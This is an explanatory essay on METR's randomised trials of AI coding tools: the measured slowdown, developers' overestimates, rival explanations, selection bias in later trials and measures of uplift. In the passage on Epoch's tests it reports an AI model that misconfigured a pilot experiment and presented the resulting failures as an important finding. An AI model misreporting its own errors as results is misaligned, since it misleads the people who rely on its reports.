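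The developers' estimate after the trial came from one question in an exit survey. They entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them half as fast, and 1 if it had made no difference. By then they had spent about 30 hours each on the tasks, but their average opinion had hardly changed. They thought AI had cut their time to 0.80 of what it would have been without AI, while the measured figure was 1.19, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.02, they would have been wrong by a factor of almost 1.3.

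This is why METR regards the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured as a more reliable finding than the slowdown. In August 2025 it explained that it had considered presenting the trial mainly as evidence that developers overestimate AI's benefits, but decided it could not honestly play down the slowdown it had measured. Many of METR's researchers thought AI was advancing quickly, so they had no obvious motive to find that it slowed people down.

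AI did not slow the developers down on the third of tasks for which they forecast the biggest time savings, 33% or more. The slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The developers seem to have ranked their tasks fairly well by how much AI would help, but they expected too much from it on all of them. That kind of error is hard to correct from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI and compares the times.

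The gap weakens any forecast that relies on people's estimates of their own speedup, such as the fourfold speedup reported in the survey of Anthropic's employees. But forecasters can't use it to determine how much to discount those estimates. Programmers in the 2022 Copilot experiment may have made the opposite mistake, since they guessed a much smaller gain than the researchers measured. A discount based on 16 developers using early-2025 tools also may not apply to anyone else.

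The slowdown slightly favours the slow-diffusion view. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI tools often do worse in use than in testing, and Becker and colleagues take the result as some evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. But *AI 2027* had also described the agents of mid-2025 as unreliable, and the forecasts of economists, whose field has many sceptics about AI's effect on productivity, were as far off as those of machine-learning experts. The slowdown attracted so much attention because almost everyone's assumptions made it improbable. Since it surprised both sides about equally, it is only weak evidence for one view over the other.

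### What the design rules out and what it leaves open

Developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so they could not make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting a task into more pull requests. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. That increase may be due to chance (p = 0.16), but it would have appeared as a productivity gain in a study that measured lines of code.

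Code written with or without AI had to satisfy the same reviewers, and the total time included any changes they asked for. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on these changes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Since every developer worked under both conditions, the slowdown can't have come from slower programmers choosing to use AI. But the task descriptions left some freedom, and developers may have done a more thorough job when AI was available. This is one of several rival explanations of the slowdown.

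The small number of developers is a more serious limitation. Each contributed between 2 and 28 tasks, and METR estimates that AI slowed 75% of the developers. They were also not a random sample of programmers.

The developers also timed themselves and knew when they were using AI. Their timing appears reliable, since on tasks with usable recordings the slowdown was 25% by video length and 24% by their own reports. The recordings are less useful for checking effort, as developers may have worked harder or taken fewer breaks under one condition than the other. Developers also used AI in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of tasks where METR had prohibited it, at least once by accident. METR excluded one further developer entirely for widespread cheating.

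The trial covered only mature projects with strict standards. Its tasks were shorter than the developers' usual ones and did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. Becker and colleagues note that their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The narrow range of work also limits what can be learned from the trial about AI research, the work METR most wanted to learn about. Four of the projects named in the paper are machine-learning libraries, and they supplied only 40 of the 246 tasks. Even those tasks involved maintaining software that researchers use rather than designing and running experiments.

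## Rival explanations of the slowdown

METR's 19% slowdown has at least five possible explanations, which lead to different expectations about later tools. The slowdown should disappear as models improve if the models of early 2025 were too weak, but better models might change much less if it came from the nature of expert work on mature projects.

### The factors METR examined

Becker and colleagues considered 20 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown. Some could have wasted the developers' time directly, and others could have been side effects of the experiment. The rest could have made the developers unusually fast without AI, or the AI unusually poor. The researchers found evidence for five factors, unclear or no evidence for nine, and evidence against six. A revised version of the paper adds one more to the unclear group. The five supported factors are:

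- The developers expected too much of AI, so they used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The evidence for these factors is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. METR randomised access to AI, but it could not randomise how well a developer knew a project, so it relied on screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between tasks. Interviewers often asked about particular hypotheses, which may have influenced the answers.

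Excessive optimism can explain why the developers kept using AI, but not why AI cost them time. A simple model shows how the other factors could have done so. Suppose a developer tries each task with AI and, if the result is unusable, does the task by hand:

expected time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

Here c is the time spent on prompting, waiting and checking, p is the probability that the result is usable, and T is the time the task takes by hand. AI saves time only if p is greater than c/T. The table applies this formula to invented numbers.

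| Case | T (minutes) | c (minutes) | p | Time with AI (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 120 | 40 | 0.5 | 100 | 17% shorter |
| The developer knows the code better | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 70 | 17% longer |
| Strict standards require more checking | 120 | 80 | 0.5 | 140 | 17% longer |
| The AI is weaker | 120 | 40 | 0.2 | 136 | 13% longer |

Quite different causes can therefore produce almost the same slowdown, and the 19% figure alone cannot tell them apart.

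### Experts have little to gain

Someone who knows a project well can often go straight to the right file, while a newcomer may have to read for hours. AI can save the newcomer much of that reading, but the expert does little of it anyway. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers more on tasks they were more familiar with.

Since 2012, one participant had maintained a project that imitates most of a web browser in JavaScript. This developer could simply sit down and write code on tasks without AI, but lost time to many false starts when using it. Working with the agent did sometimes feel more engaging.

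Since the developers were free to ignore AI, expertise alone should have shrunk their gain towards zero, not turned it into a loss. Expertise explains a slowdown only if they also misjudged when AI would help. An expert should also be able to check AI's output faster than a newcomer, which would lower c as well as T.

Even a very reliable AI would have a limited effect on experts if checking remained slow. In the model, uplift cannot exceed T/c, even if every result is usable. For the expert in the table, this limit is 60/40, or 1.5. To raise it, developers would need to check faster or trust the AI enough to check less.

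### High standards and unwritten context

Code that works may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain a project. The browser project's maintainer asked an agent to write many tests for known bugs. Tests in neighbouring files showed the expected style, but the agent left out links to the bug reports and invented scenarios instead of reproducing the reported ones. After many changes to the prompt, it wrote three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong again.

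The models also struggled to implement web standards, which are written so precisely that turning them into code should be easy. They tended to rely on outdated knowledge of a standard instead of reading the current text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying to add a numerical constant that was not in the standard, because older parts of it had similar constants.

But these examples only partly support the explanation that the AI lacked unwritten context. The neighbouring tests and the web standards were available to read, so the AI failed to use written context. A better model might use it without any change to the project. The explanation is stronger where only a maintainer knows the relevant information, such as the reason for rejecting an earlier design.

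Maintainers can also write such knowledge down. This participant wrote no project-specific instructions for the AI, judging that nine tasks over a few weekends would not justify the effort. A company with hundreds of programmers could justify it more easily because it would use the instructions for far more work. Writing them would fit the slow-diffusion view's emphasis on changes in how people work, although it might take weeks rather than decades.

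### The developers were new to the tools

Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. During training, METR checked that they could use it to edit files in their own projects and undo unwanted changes, but this is a low standard of skill. The trial gave them roughly 15 hours of work with AI, after years of working on their projects without it.

Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during developers' first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI, and the researchers thought it plausible that very skilled users would benefit. This is suggestive, but one person could have been faster for many other reasons.

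The browser project's maintainer had little experience with agents but doubted that this was a major cause of the slowdown, because the tools were not hard to learn. Someone who is not yet skilled with a tool may misjudge how much further skill would help. The maintainer also expected better results from giving detailed instructions to several agents at once, which is a different way of working that takes practice.

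### The tools were too weak

Coding agents were still new when the trial began. Cursor had just made its agent mode the default, and Anthropic released Claude Code as an early preview during the trial's first month. The browser project's maintainer tried the preview but gave up because of a networking problem. Agents in the trial could get stuck on jobs as simple as putting filenames in alphabetical order, and they had trouble with changes to more than one repository.

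METR's time horizons support this explanation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, while tasks in the trial took two hours on average. The true gap was probably larger, because the horizon is based on the times of people new to a project, who would have needed longer than the trial's experts to do the same work.

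AI's weakness at long tasks cannot explain why even limited help failed to produce a gain. Developers can ask for one function or an explanation of an error without needing the AI to finish the whole task, and almost everyone who made a forecast expected this kind of help to save time.

METR's later estimates put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. One would expect this if weak tools had caused the slowdown, but also if developers had become more skilled at using AI, so the estimates do not show which factor mattered more.

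### The sample was small or unusual

The trial had only sixteen developers, so bad luck could have affected the result. The browser project's maintainer wondered about this after two tasks with AI took far longer than forecast. Speeding up a test suite took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and a batch of new tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour. Together they overran by almost seven hours, more than a fifth of the maintainer's working time in the trial.

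The two tasks with AI that overran had much less influence on METR's estimate, because the regression uses logarithms and covers 246 tasks. By a rough calculation, if both had taken exactly as long as forecast, the slowdown would have fallen from 19% to about 16%. Removing only tasks with AI that overran would also be unfair, since some tasks without AI overran too.

Chance is also a poor explanation for the absence of the large speedup that the developers had forecast.

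The unusual sample is a separate problem. METR recruited through its professional networks and by contacting active contributors to popular projects, so its participants were experts in the kind of code where AI might help least. A larger trial of similar people would measure the effect more precisely but still provide little evidence about ordinary programmers.

### Why benchmarks and the trial disagreed

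AI slowed the developers in METR's trial, yet it was solving difficult benchmark problems, and many programmers reported that it helped them a great deal. METR considered three ways to reconcile these findings. The trial might have understated AI's abilities, the benchmarks and anecdotes might have overstated them, or each might have been accurate for a different kind of work.

Differences between the tasks explain at least part of the disagreement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks used to measure time horizons are self-contained and well specified, and software can score the answers. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

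A horizon also combines tasks that an agent can always do with tasks it can never do. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months after the trial ended, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who could tell these groups apart would save a lot of time by using AI only where it worked, but METR's developers could tell them apart only roughly.

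### Longer horizons and the newest models

The gap between benchmarks and real work should have closed by now if weak models were its only cause. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

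The trend is better established than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

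Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

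Tasks that depend on judgement remain harder for AI models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended work.

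Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the models did tasks such as graphic design and research planning, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

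In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employer would have to find and correct such a mistake before using any of the work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models from the next generation, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard either. This supports the view that high standards and missing context are still obstacles. But Epoch had already removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops the tasks models master will understate their progress. Epoch also did not measure whether its staff would have finished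 faster by correcting the models' drafts.

Programming and research work at AI companies shows a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This suggests a horizon of a few hours on that work, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. The comparison is loose because the models and the methods of estimating human time may differ.

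Such a gap matters more if it is growing. If horizons on real work stayed at a tenth of those on benchmarks and both doubled every 3.6 months, horizons on real work would lag by only about a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is widening. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those seen in real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

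Those ratios rely on a conversion from Epoch's capability index, so they do not compare direct measurements. Another problem, which Naam discusses, is that some tasks may be impossible. If more than 20% of a company's tasks were impossible as written, no model could reach an 80% success rate. The widening gap would be important evidence for slow diffusion if it held up in direct measurements of the same models over time.

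### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen with later tools if each explanation was the main cause of the slowdown.

| Main cause | Prediction for later tools | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have little to gain | Newcomers speed up much more than long-standing maintainers | Slow diffusion, if the difference persists |
| High standards and missing context | Gains appear on small new projects first and reach mature ones only after people reorganise the work | Slow diffusion, if the obstacles persist |
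| Developers were new to the tools | Speed improves with practice, even with the same model | Neither, unless learning proves very slow |
| The tools were too weak | The same kind of expert speeds up on the same kind of project as models improve | Fast transformation |
| The sample was small or unusual | A larger trial with the 2025 tools finds little or no slowdown, or different workers get a different result | Neither |

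Both views could accept that AI in early 2025 did little for experts on mature projects. Explanations based on expertise and high standards support the slow-diffusion view only if these factors still limit gains from models that can complete much longer tasks. Epoch's results suggest that some of these limits remain, but the results come from a single organisation and cover a short period.

Weak tools as an explanation for the slowdown fit the fast-transformation view better, because its proponents expect improved models to overcome many obstacles without each workplace having to solve them separately. If experts gained large speedups on mature projects with little reorganisation, that would be evidence against the slow-diffusion view for single tasks, but it would not show whether their employers released more software.

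Researchers could test whether weak tools or inexperience with AI caused the slowdown by giving old and new models to developers with equal practice in using AI. They could test how much expertise matters by assigning the same tasks to maintainers and newcomers. Either experiment would still need a control group willing to work without AI.

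## Why the experiment became hard to repeat

A second trial with better tools could have shown whether weak models caused the slowdown. METR started one in August 2025, but a growing share of developers did not want to give up AI for half of their work. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that they were unreliable.

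### Faster on paper

The new experiment had 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new recruits, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recently started. METR randomised tasks as before, but many developers now used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

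| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

METR reports "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The minus sign refers to the change in time, so the developers were faster with AI. Some readers turned this into an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects that METR made no such claim, because it considered the data too compromised. The conversion is also wrong, since an 18% cut in time means 22% more work per hour.

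Neither group's result is clearly different from zero, and the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. The returning developers' change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the fall in their relative task time at 31%, with a range of about 5% to 50%. However, that calculation treats them as a separate sample, when they were ten of the original 16 developers and had chosen to come back.

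Results can change greatly between two trials even if AI has not improved. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a LessWrong reanalysis of the first trial, assumed that AI's effect varies between populations as much as the effects in medical and economic trials do. If so, repeat trials could find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase with no progress in AI. This is a good reason not to compare the new recruits with the original developers. Variation between populations matters less for the ten developers who returned, although their tasks and their skill with AI had also changed.

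### Missing developers and missing tasks

To join the experiment, developers had to agree to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. More of them refused than before, and METR thinks it lost the developers who expected the most from AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Developers who joined could still withhold tasks. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

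An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 200 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 100 of them and 60% on the other 100, which suit an agent well, so the true average saving is 35%. The developer submits all of the tasks with the small saving but only 25 of those that suit an agent. The researchers then find a saving of

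(100 × 10% + 25 × 60%) ÷ 125 = 20%

Random assignment gives the correct answer for the 125 submitted tasks, 20%, but that figure is too low for the developer's work as a whole.

The distortion can also reverse the measured trend. Suppose a better model saves 80% on the tasks that suit an agent, and the developer now submits only ten of them. The true saving rises to 45%, but the measured saving falls to about 16%. Forecasters comparing repeated trials could conclude that uplift is shrinking when it is growing. This is a practical danger because METR expects selection to become more severe as models improve.

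METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. If the developer who avoided 20-hour issues had submitted one and been assigned to do it without AI, the 18 extra hours would have paid $2,700 at the old rate but only $900 at the new one. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals. But the pay and the tools changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

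### Unfinished work and overlapping agents

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unlike holding tasks back, this happens after the random assignment, so it makes the two sets of tasks differ.

Suppose a developer has four tasks to do without AI. Each is forecast to take two hours, but they would actually take one, two, two and seven hours, an average of three. If similar tasks take two hours with AI, AI saves a third of the time. But if the developer abandons the seven-hour task, the other three average 1 hour 40 minutes, and AI appears to make the work 20% slower. Adjusting for the forecasts cannot correct this, because all four tasks had the same forecast.

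Agents also made it harder to define how long a task took. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on something unrelated for the 50 minutes it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. Recording an hour would be too much, because most of it also went into other work, but ten minutes may be too little if the developer kept glancing at the agent or lost concentration when switching. Several participants told METR that such times were hard to report.

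Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, so the time saved on those tasks may not measure how much more value they produced. Some said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests and amount of documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. The time saved overstates the benefit of AI if the work was worse with it, and understates the benefit if the work was better.

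METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. The missing people and tasks support this conclusion because they push the estimate down, but timing errors and differences in quality could push it either way. So could chance, since both intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR adds that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It also notes that the missing people are likely to be the most active users of AI, whose results may be of most interest.

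### Clues in the remaining data

METR published its data, so others could check whether AI helped more on some tasks than on others. Losing tasks would do little harm to the estimate if the effect were the same on every task. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a time saving of 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

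TFD also estimated the effect for each developer. The largest saving was 25%, compared with an average of 7% in that model. With only about 14 tasks per developer, the individual estimates are imprecise, and the highest of the 57 is probably due partly to luck.

Both patterns are what one would expect if the experiment had lost the tasks and people that AI helps most. But they are only suggestive, since TFD did not calculate how uncertain the differences were and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger gap.

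TFD then made a rough adjustment for missing developers and tasks by assuming that the experiment had lost half of each. It assumed that the missing developers benefited as much as the most-helped person in the sample, and that savings on the missing tasks were seven percentage points larger. This gave an overall time saving of about 20%, or a time uplift of 1.25. TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and did not offer the figure as a best guess.

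The assumption about tasks looks too generous, because 30% to 50% is the share of *developers* who held some tasks back, and the share of tasks they held back may be much smaller. But the calculation may be too cautious in assuming that the missing work would have saved no more time than the submitted work suggests. The developer who expected to finish 20-hour issues in two hours expected a tenfold uplift. That expectation may have been badly wrong, as developers' expectations were in the first trial, but nobody can check it with data on other tasks.

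### Comparing a new model with an old one

Every obvious fix has a drawback. METR considered assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise because researchers could no longer compare the same person under both conditions. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they would cover less of a developer's ordinary work. METR has also surveyed technical workers about the speed and value of their work.

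*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Researchers would set fixed tasks, estimate how long each would take a person without AI, and time people doing them with the latest tools. Building a basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, might count as 80 hours of unaided work. The post estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with specialists. The method's weakness is the estimate of unaided time. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours, the true uplift is half what the researchers report. This error cancels out when they compare two models on the same task, because both uplifts use the same estimate.

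*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's pilot of a design that needs no estimate of how long the work would take without AI. All participants used AI, but they were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They all had to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing AI model to a particular use, so the task was closer to AI research than most of the maintenance work in the first trial.

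Each participant had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached by the end. METR therefore reports a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8) from replacing the old model with the new one.

The design removes several of the earlier distortions. Participants have less reason to refuse, since nobody has to work without AI, and they cannot hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Measuring active human time also avoids having to decide how to count the hours when an agent runs alone, but a model that took longer to run would score no worse.

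The 1.8 ratio needs careful interpretation, partly because it comes from one task in a pilot. People who optimise a program also often find the big improvements early and only small ones later. If those with Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped improving their scripts by the fifth hour, people with a slightly better model could have reached the same level in about half the time. A large ratio in time can therefore go with a small difference in the finished script. The task also suits AI models because a computer can check the score.

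The biggest drawback of comparing a newer model with an older one is that it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The ratio of 1.8 would be the same if uplift had risen from 1 to 1.8, from 2 to 3.6, or from 0.84, the figure in the first trial, to about 1.5, but the amount of work AI adds would be very different in each case. Researchers could link a series of such comparisons by multiplying the gains, so that 1.8 followed by 1.5 would make 2.7, but the errors would accumulate too. People might also come to refuse to work with the older model, just as they refused to work without AI.

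The loss is less serious for the dispute between the two views than it seems, because repeated comparisons between models could still measure how fast uplift grows on the chosen tasks. Forecasts such as Kokotajlo's mostly depend on that growth rate. The comparisons would not show whether uplift grows at the same rate in the rest of a researcher's work.

### Whether refusal is evidence

A developer who refuses to work without AI gives up paid work on a project of their own choosing, so the refusal is more informative than a favourable answer in a survey. Bowley takes it to mean that developers have become so reliant on AI that they will not work without it. This is a stronger claim than METR's own, which is that an increased share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI.

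Developers' refusal to work without AI does not show that it makes them much faster. Developers in the first trial kept choosing AI even though their tasks took longer with it. People may prefer AI because it makes work less tiring, or because they have lost the habit of working without it. Some may have thought $50 an hour was too little.

Refusal was somewhat more likely on the fast-transformation view, which predicted that agents would quickly become useful to programmers. But people also refuse to give up normal technologies. Few office workers would agree to spend half their week without email, and that is little evidence of how quickly email raised national output. Rapid adoption by individual programmers is also compatible with the slow-diffusion view. To use invented numbers again, if the refusals had a probability of 80% on the fast-transformation view and 60% on the slow-diffusion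 view, they would move even odds only to 4:3 in favour of fast transformation.

METR could learn more by measuring how much developers would have to be paid to give up AI. It could offer randomly chosen developers different hourly rates to join the same experiment. If most refusals disappeared at $150 an hour, low pay would explain much of the problem. If many developers still refused at $500, mild preference or habit would be a poor explanation, and it would be more likely that they expected to lose a lot of output without AI.

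## Time saved and value produced

The payment a developer would want for giving up AI depends on the value of the work it makes possible, which can differ greatly from the time it saves. When some tasks become quick, people do more of them, including tasks they would not have bothered with before. In May 2026 METR defined three measures of uplift that treat this change in different ways:

- **Uplift on old tasks:** the time that a typical day's tasks from before AI would take without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
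- **Uplift on new tasks:** the same ratio for the tasks people choose now that AI is available, whether or not they use it for all of them.
- **Uplift in value:** the value a person produces with AI, divided by the value they produced without it, when they choose their tasks freely in both cases.

### One engineer, three answers

METR's example is an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. Before AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so the day now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

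The old tasks took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift in time of 8/6, or 33%. The new tasks take eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift in time of 12/8, or 50%. To calculate the uplift in value, METR supposes that

value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests)

Value therefore rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or by 41%.

In a more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. An engineer who splits the day equally between the two tasks goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each, and the three measures differ by much more.

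| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (time) | 8/6, or 33% | 8/4.8, or 67% |
| Value | 5.66/4, or 41% | 4/1.79, or 124% |
| New tasks (time) | 12/8, or 50% | 24/8, or 200% |

The choice of measure matters more for coding agents, which can greatly speed up some tasks, than it did for the autocomplete tools of 2022.

### Why value falls in between, and when it doesn't

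Under some conditions, the three measures always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first example shows why. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix of tasks and do a third more of everything. That day would be worth 33% more than the old one, so the day the engineer chooses must be worth at least 33% more. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new day's work in eight hours but preferred the old day, so two thirds of the new day's work is worth no more than the old day's. The whole new day is therefore worth at most 50% more. Economists use the same argument to measure the cost of living when shoppers switch to goods that have become cheaper.

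Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) state the conditions in *Formal Uplift*. The worker must have a single goal and use the available time in the best way to achieve it, and doing twice as much of every task must produce twice the value. METR adds that workers must know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in its first trial did not.

This order can fail if people are wrong about where AI helps. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly thinks AI helps with documents, and writes six documents and four pull requests in eight hours. This work would have taken ten hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 25%, less than the 33% on old tasks. By METR's formula, value rises by only 22%, which is below both. People may also use a tool to learn it, or have little incentive to be productive. Because there is no standard way to divide work into tasks, two researchers could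 get different results from the same day.

Mistakes are another reason that time saved can differ from value. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a formula for the saving that remains after someone has dealt with them:

net saving per task = τT − δc

Here T is the average time a task takes without AI, and τ is the share of that time AI saves. δ is the increase in the share of tasks handed over with a defect, and c is the number of minutes later lost to each defect. If AI saves 20% of an hour-long task but adds a defect to five more tasks in every 100, the saving disappears once more than 12/0.05 = 240 minutes are lost to each defect. A wrong figure in a board paper might take up that much time, though a wrong colour on a slide rarely would.

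### How well one kind of work replaces another

Value can fall anywhere between the two time measures, depending on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero if the engineer needs documents and pull requests in fixed proportions, and higher if extra pull requests can make up for missing documents. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, uses a standard formula for uplift in value:

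U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes it. When σ is 1, the formula becomes g^β, which matches METR's square-root example. The next table applies the formula to the engineer whose pull requests become five times faster. The last column shows the uplift in value if pull requests took no time.

| Elasticity σ | Old tasks (time) | Value | New tasks (time) | Value if coding were instant |
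|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 78% | 92% | 152% |
| 1 | 67% | 124% | 200% | No limit |
| 2 | 67% | 200% | 333% | No limit |

The same tool can therefore raise value by 67% or 200%, depending on how coding combines with the rest of the job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production. That is a different quantity from the elasticity between one engineer's documents and pull requests, but if the two are similar in size, the gain in value is much closer to the uplift on old tasks.

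### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it easy. As an example, Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working app at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now took minutes, but the gain in value was modest. If the apps had been worth much more, it might have made sense to build some of them before.

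The uplift on new tasks can overstate gains in value without limit. Suppose someone spends seven hours on work that AI does not speed up and one hour using AI to build an app that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The eight hours of work would have taken 107 hours without AI, so the uplift on the new tasks is 107/8, or about 13, while the uplift on the old tasks is 1. If the app is worth about as much as the hour of ordinary work it replaced, the total value produced is about the same as before.

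Cadillac tasks still have some value, since people choose to spend time on them. Kwa reasons that if someone chooses to do a task that AI makes 25 times faster, work that would take an hour by hand should be worth at least 4% of an hour of their ordinary coding. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

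Tasks that nobody would have done without AI may make up a large part of AI-assisted work. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, which implied speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as loose upper bounds on the true productivity gain. In a small check on one person's work, about 3.5 of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these accounted for 47% of the estimated unaided time. In an internal survey at Anthropic, an estimated 27% of Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done.

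The transcripts also leave out work done without the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold uplift in time and four hours in meetings. Over the whole day, the uplift on new tasks is 2.5. If the researcher's day was also split equally before AI, the uplift on old tasks is only 1.6, and the uplift in value by METR's square-root formula is 2.

### What technical workers report

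Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about value in three ways:

- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

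The median uplift in value was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, while the median uplift in speed was 3. The inequality predicts this order if people answered the speed question about their new tasks, but METR had expected a larger gap. For example, an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website 30 times faster than by hand would have an uplift in time of at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website were of little use.

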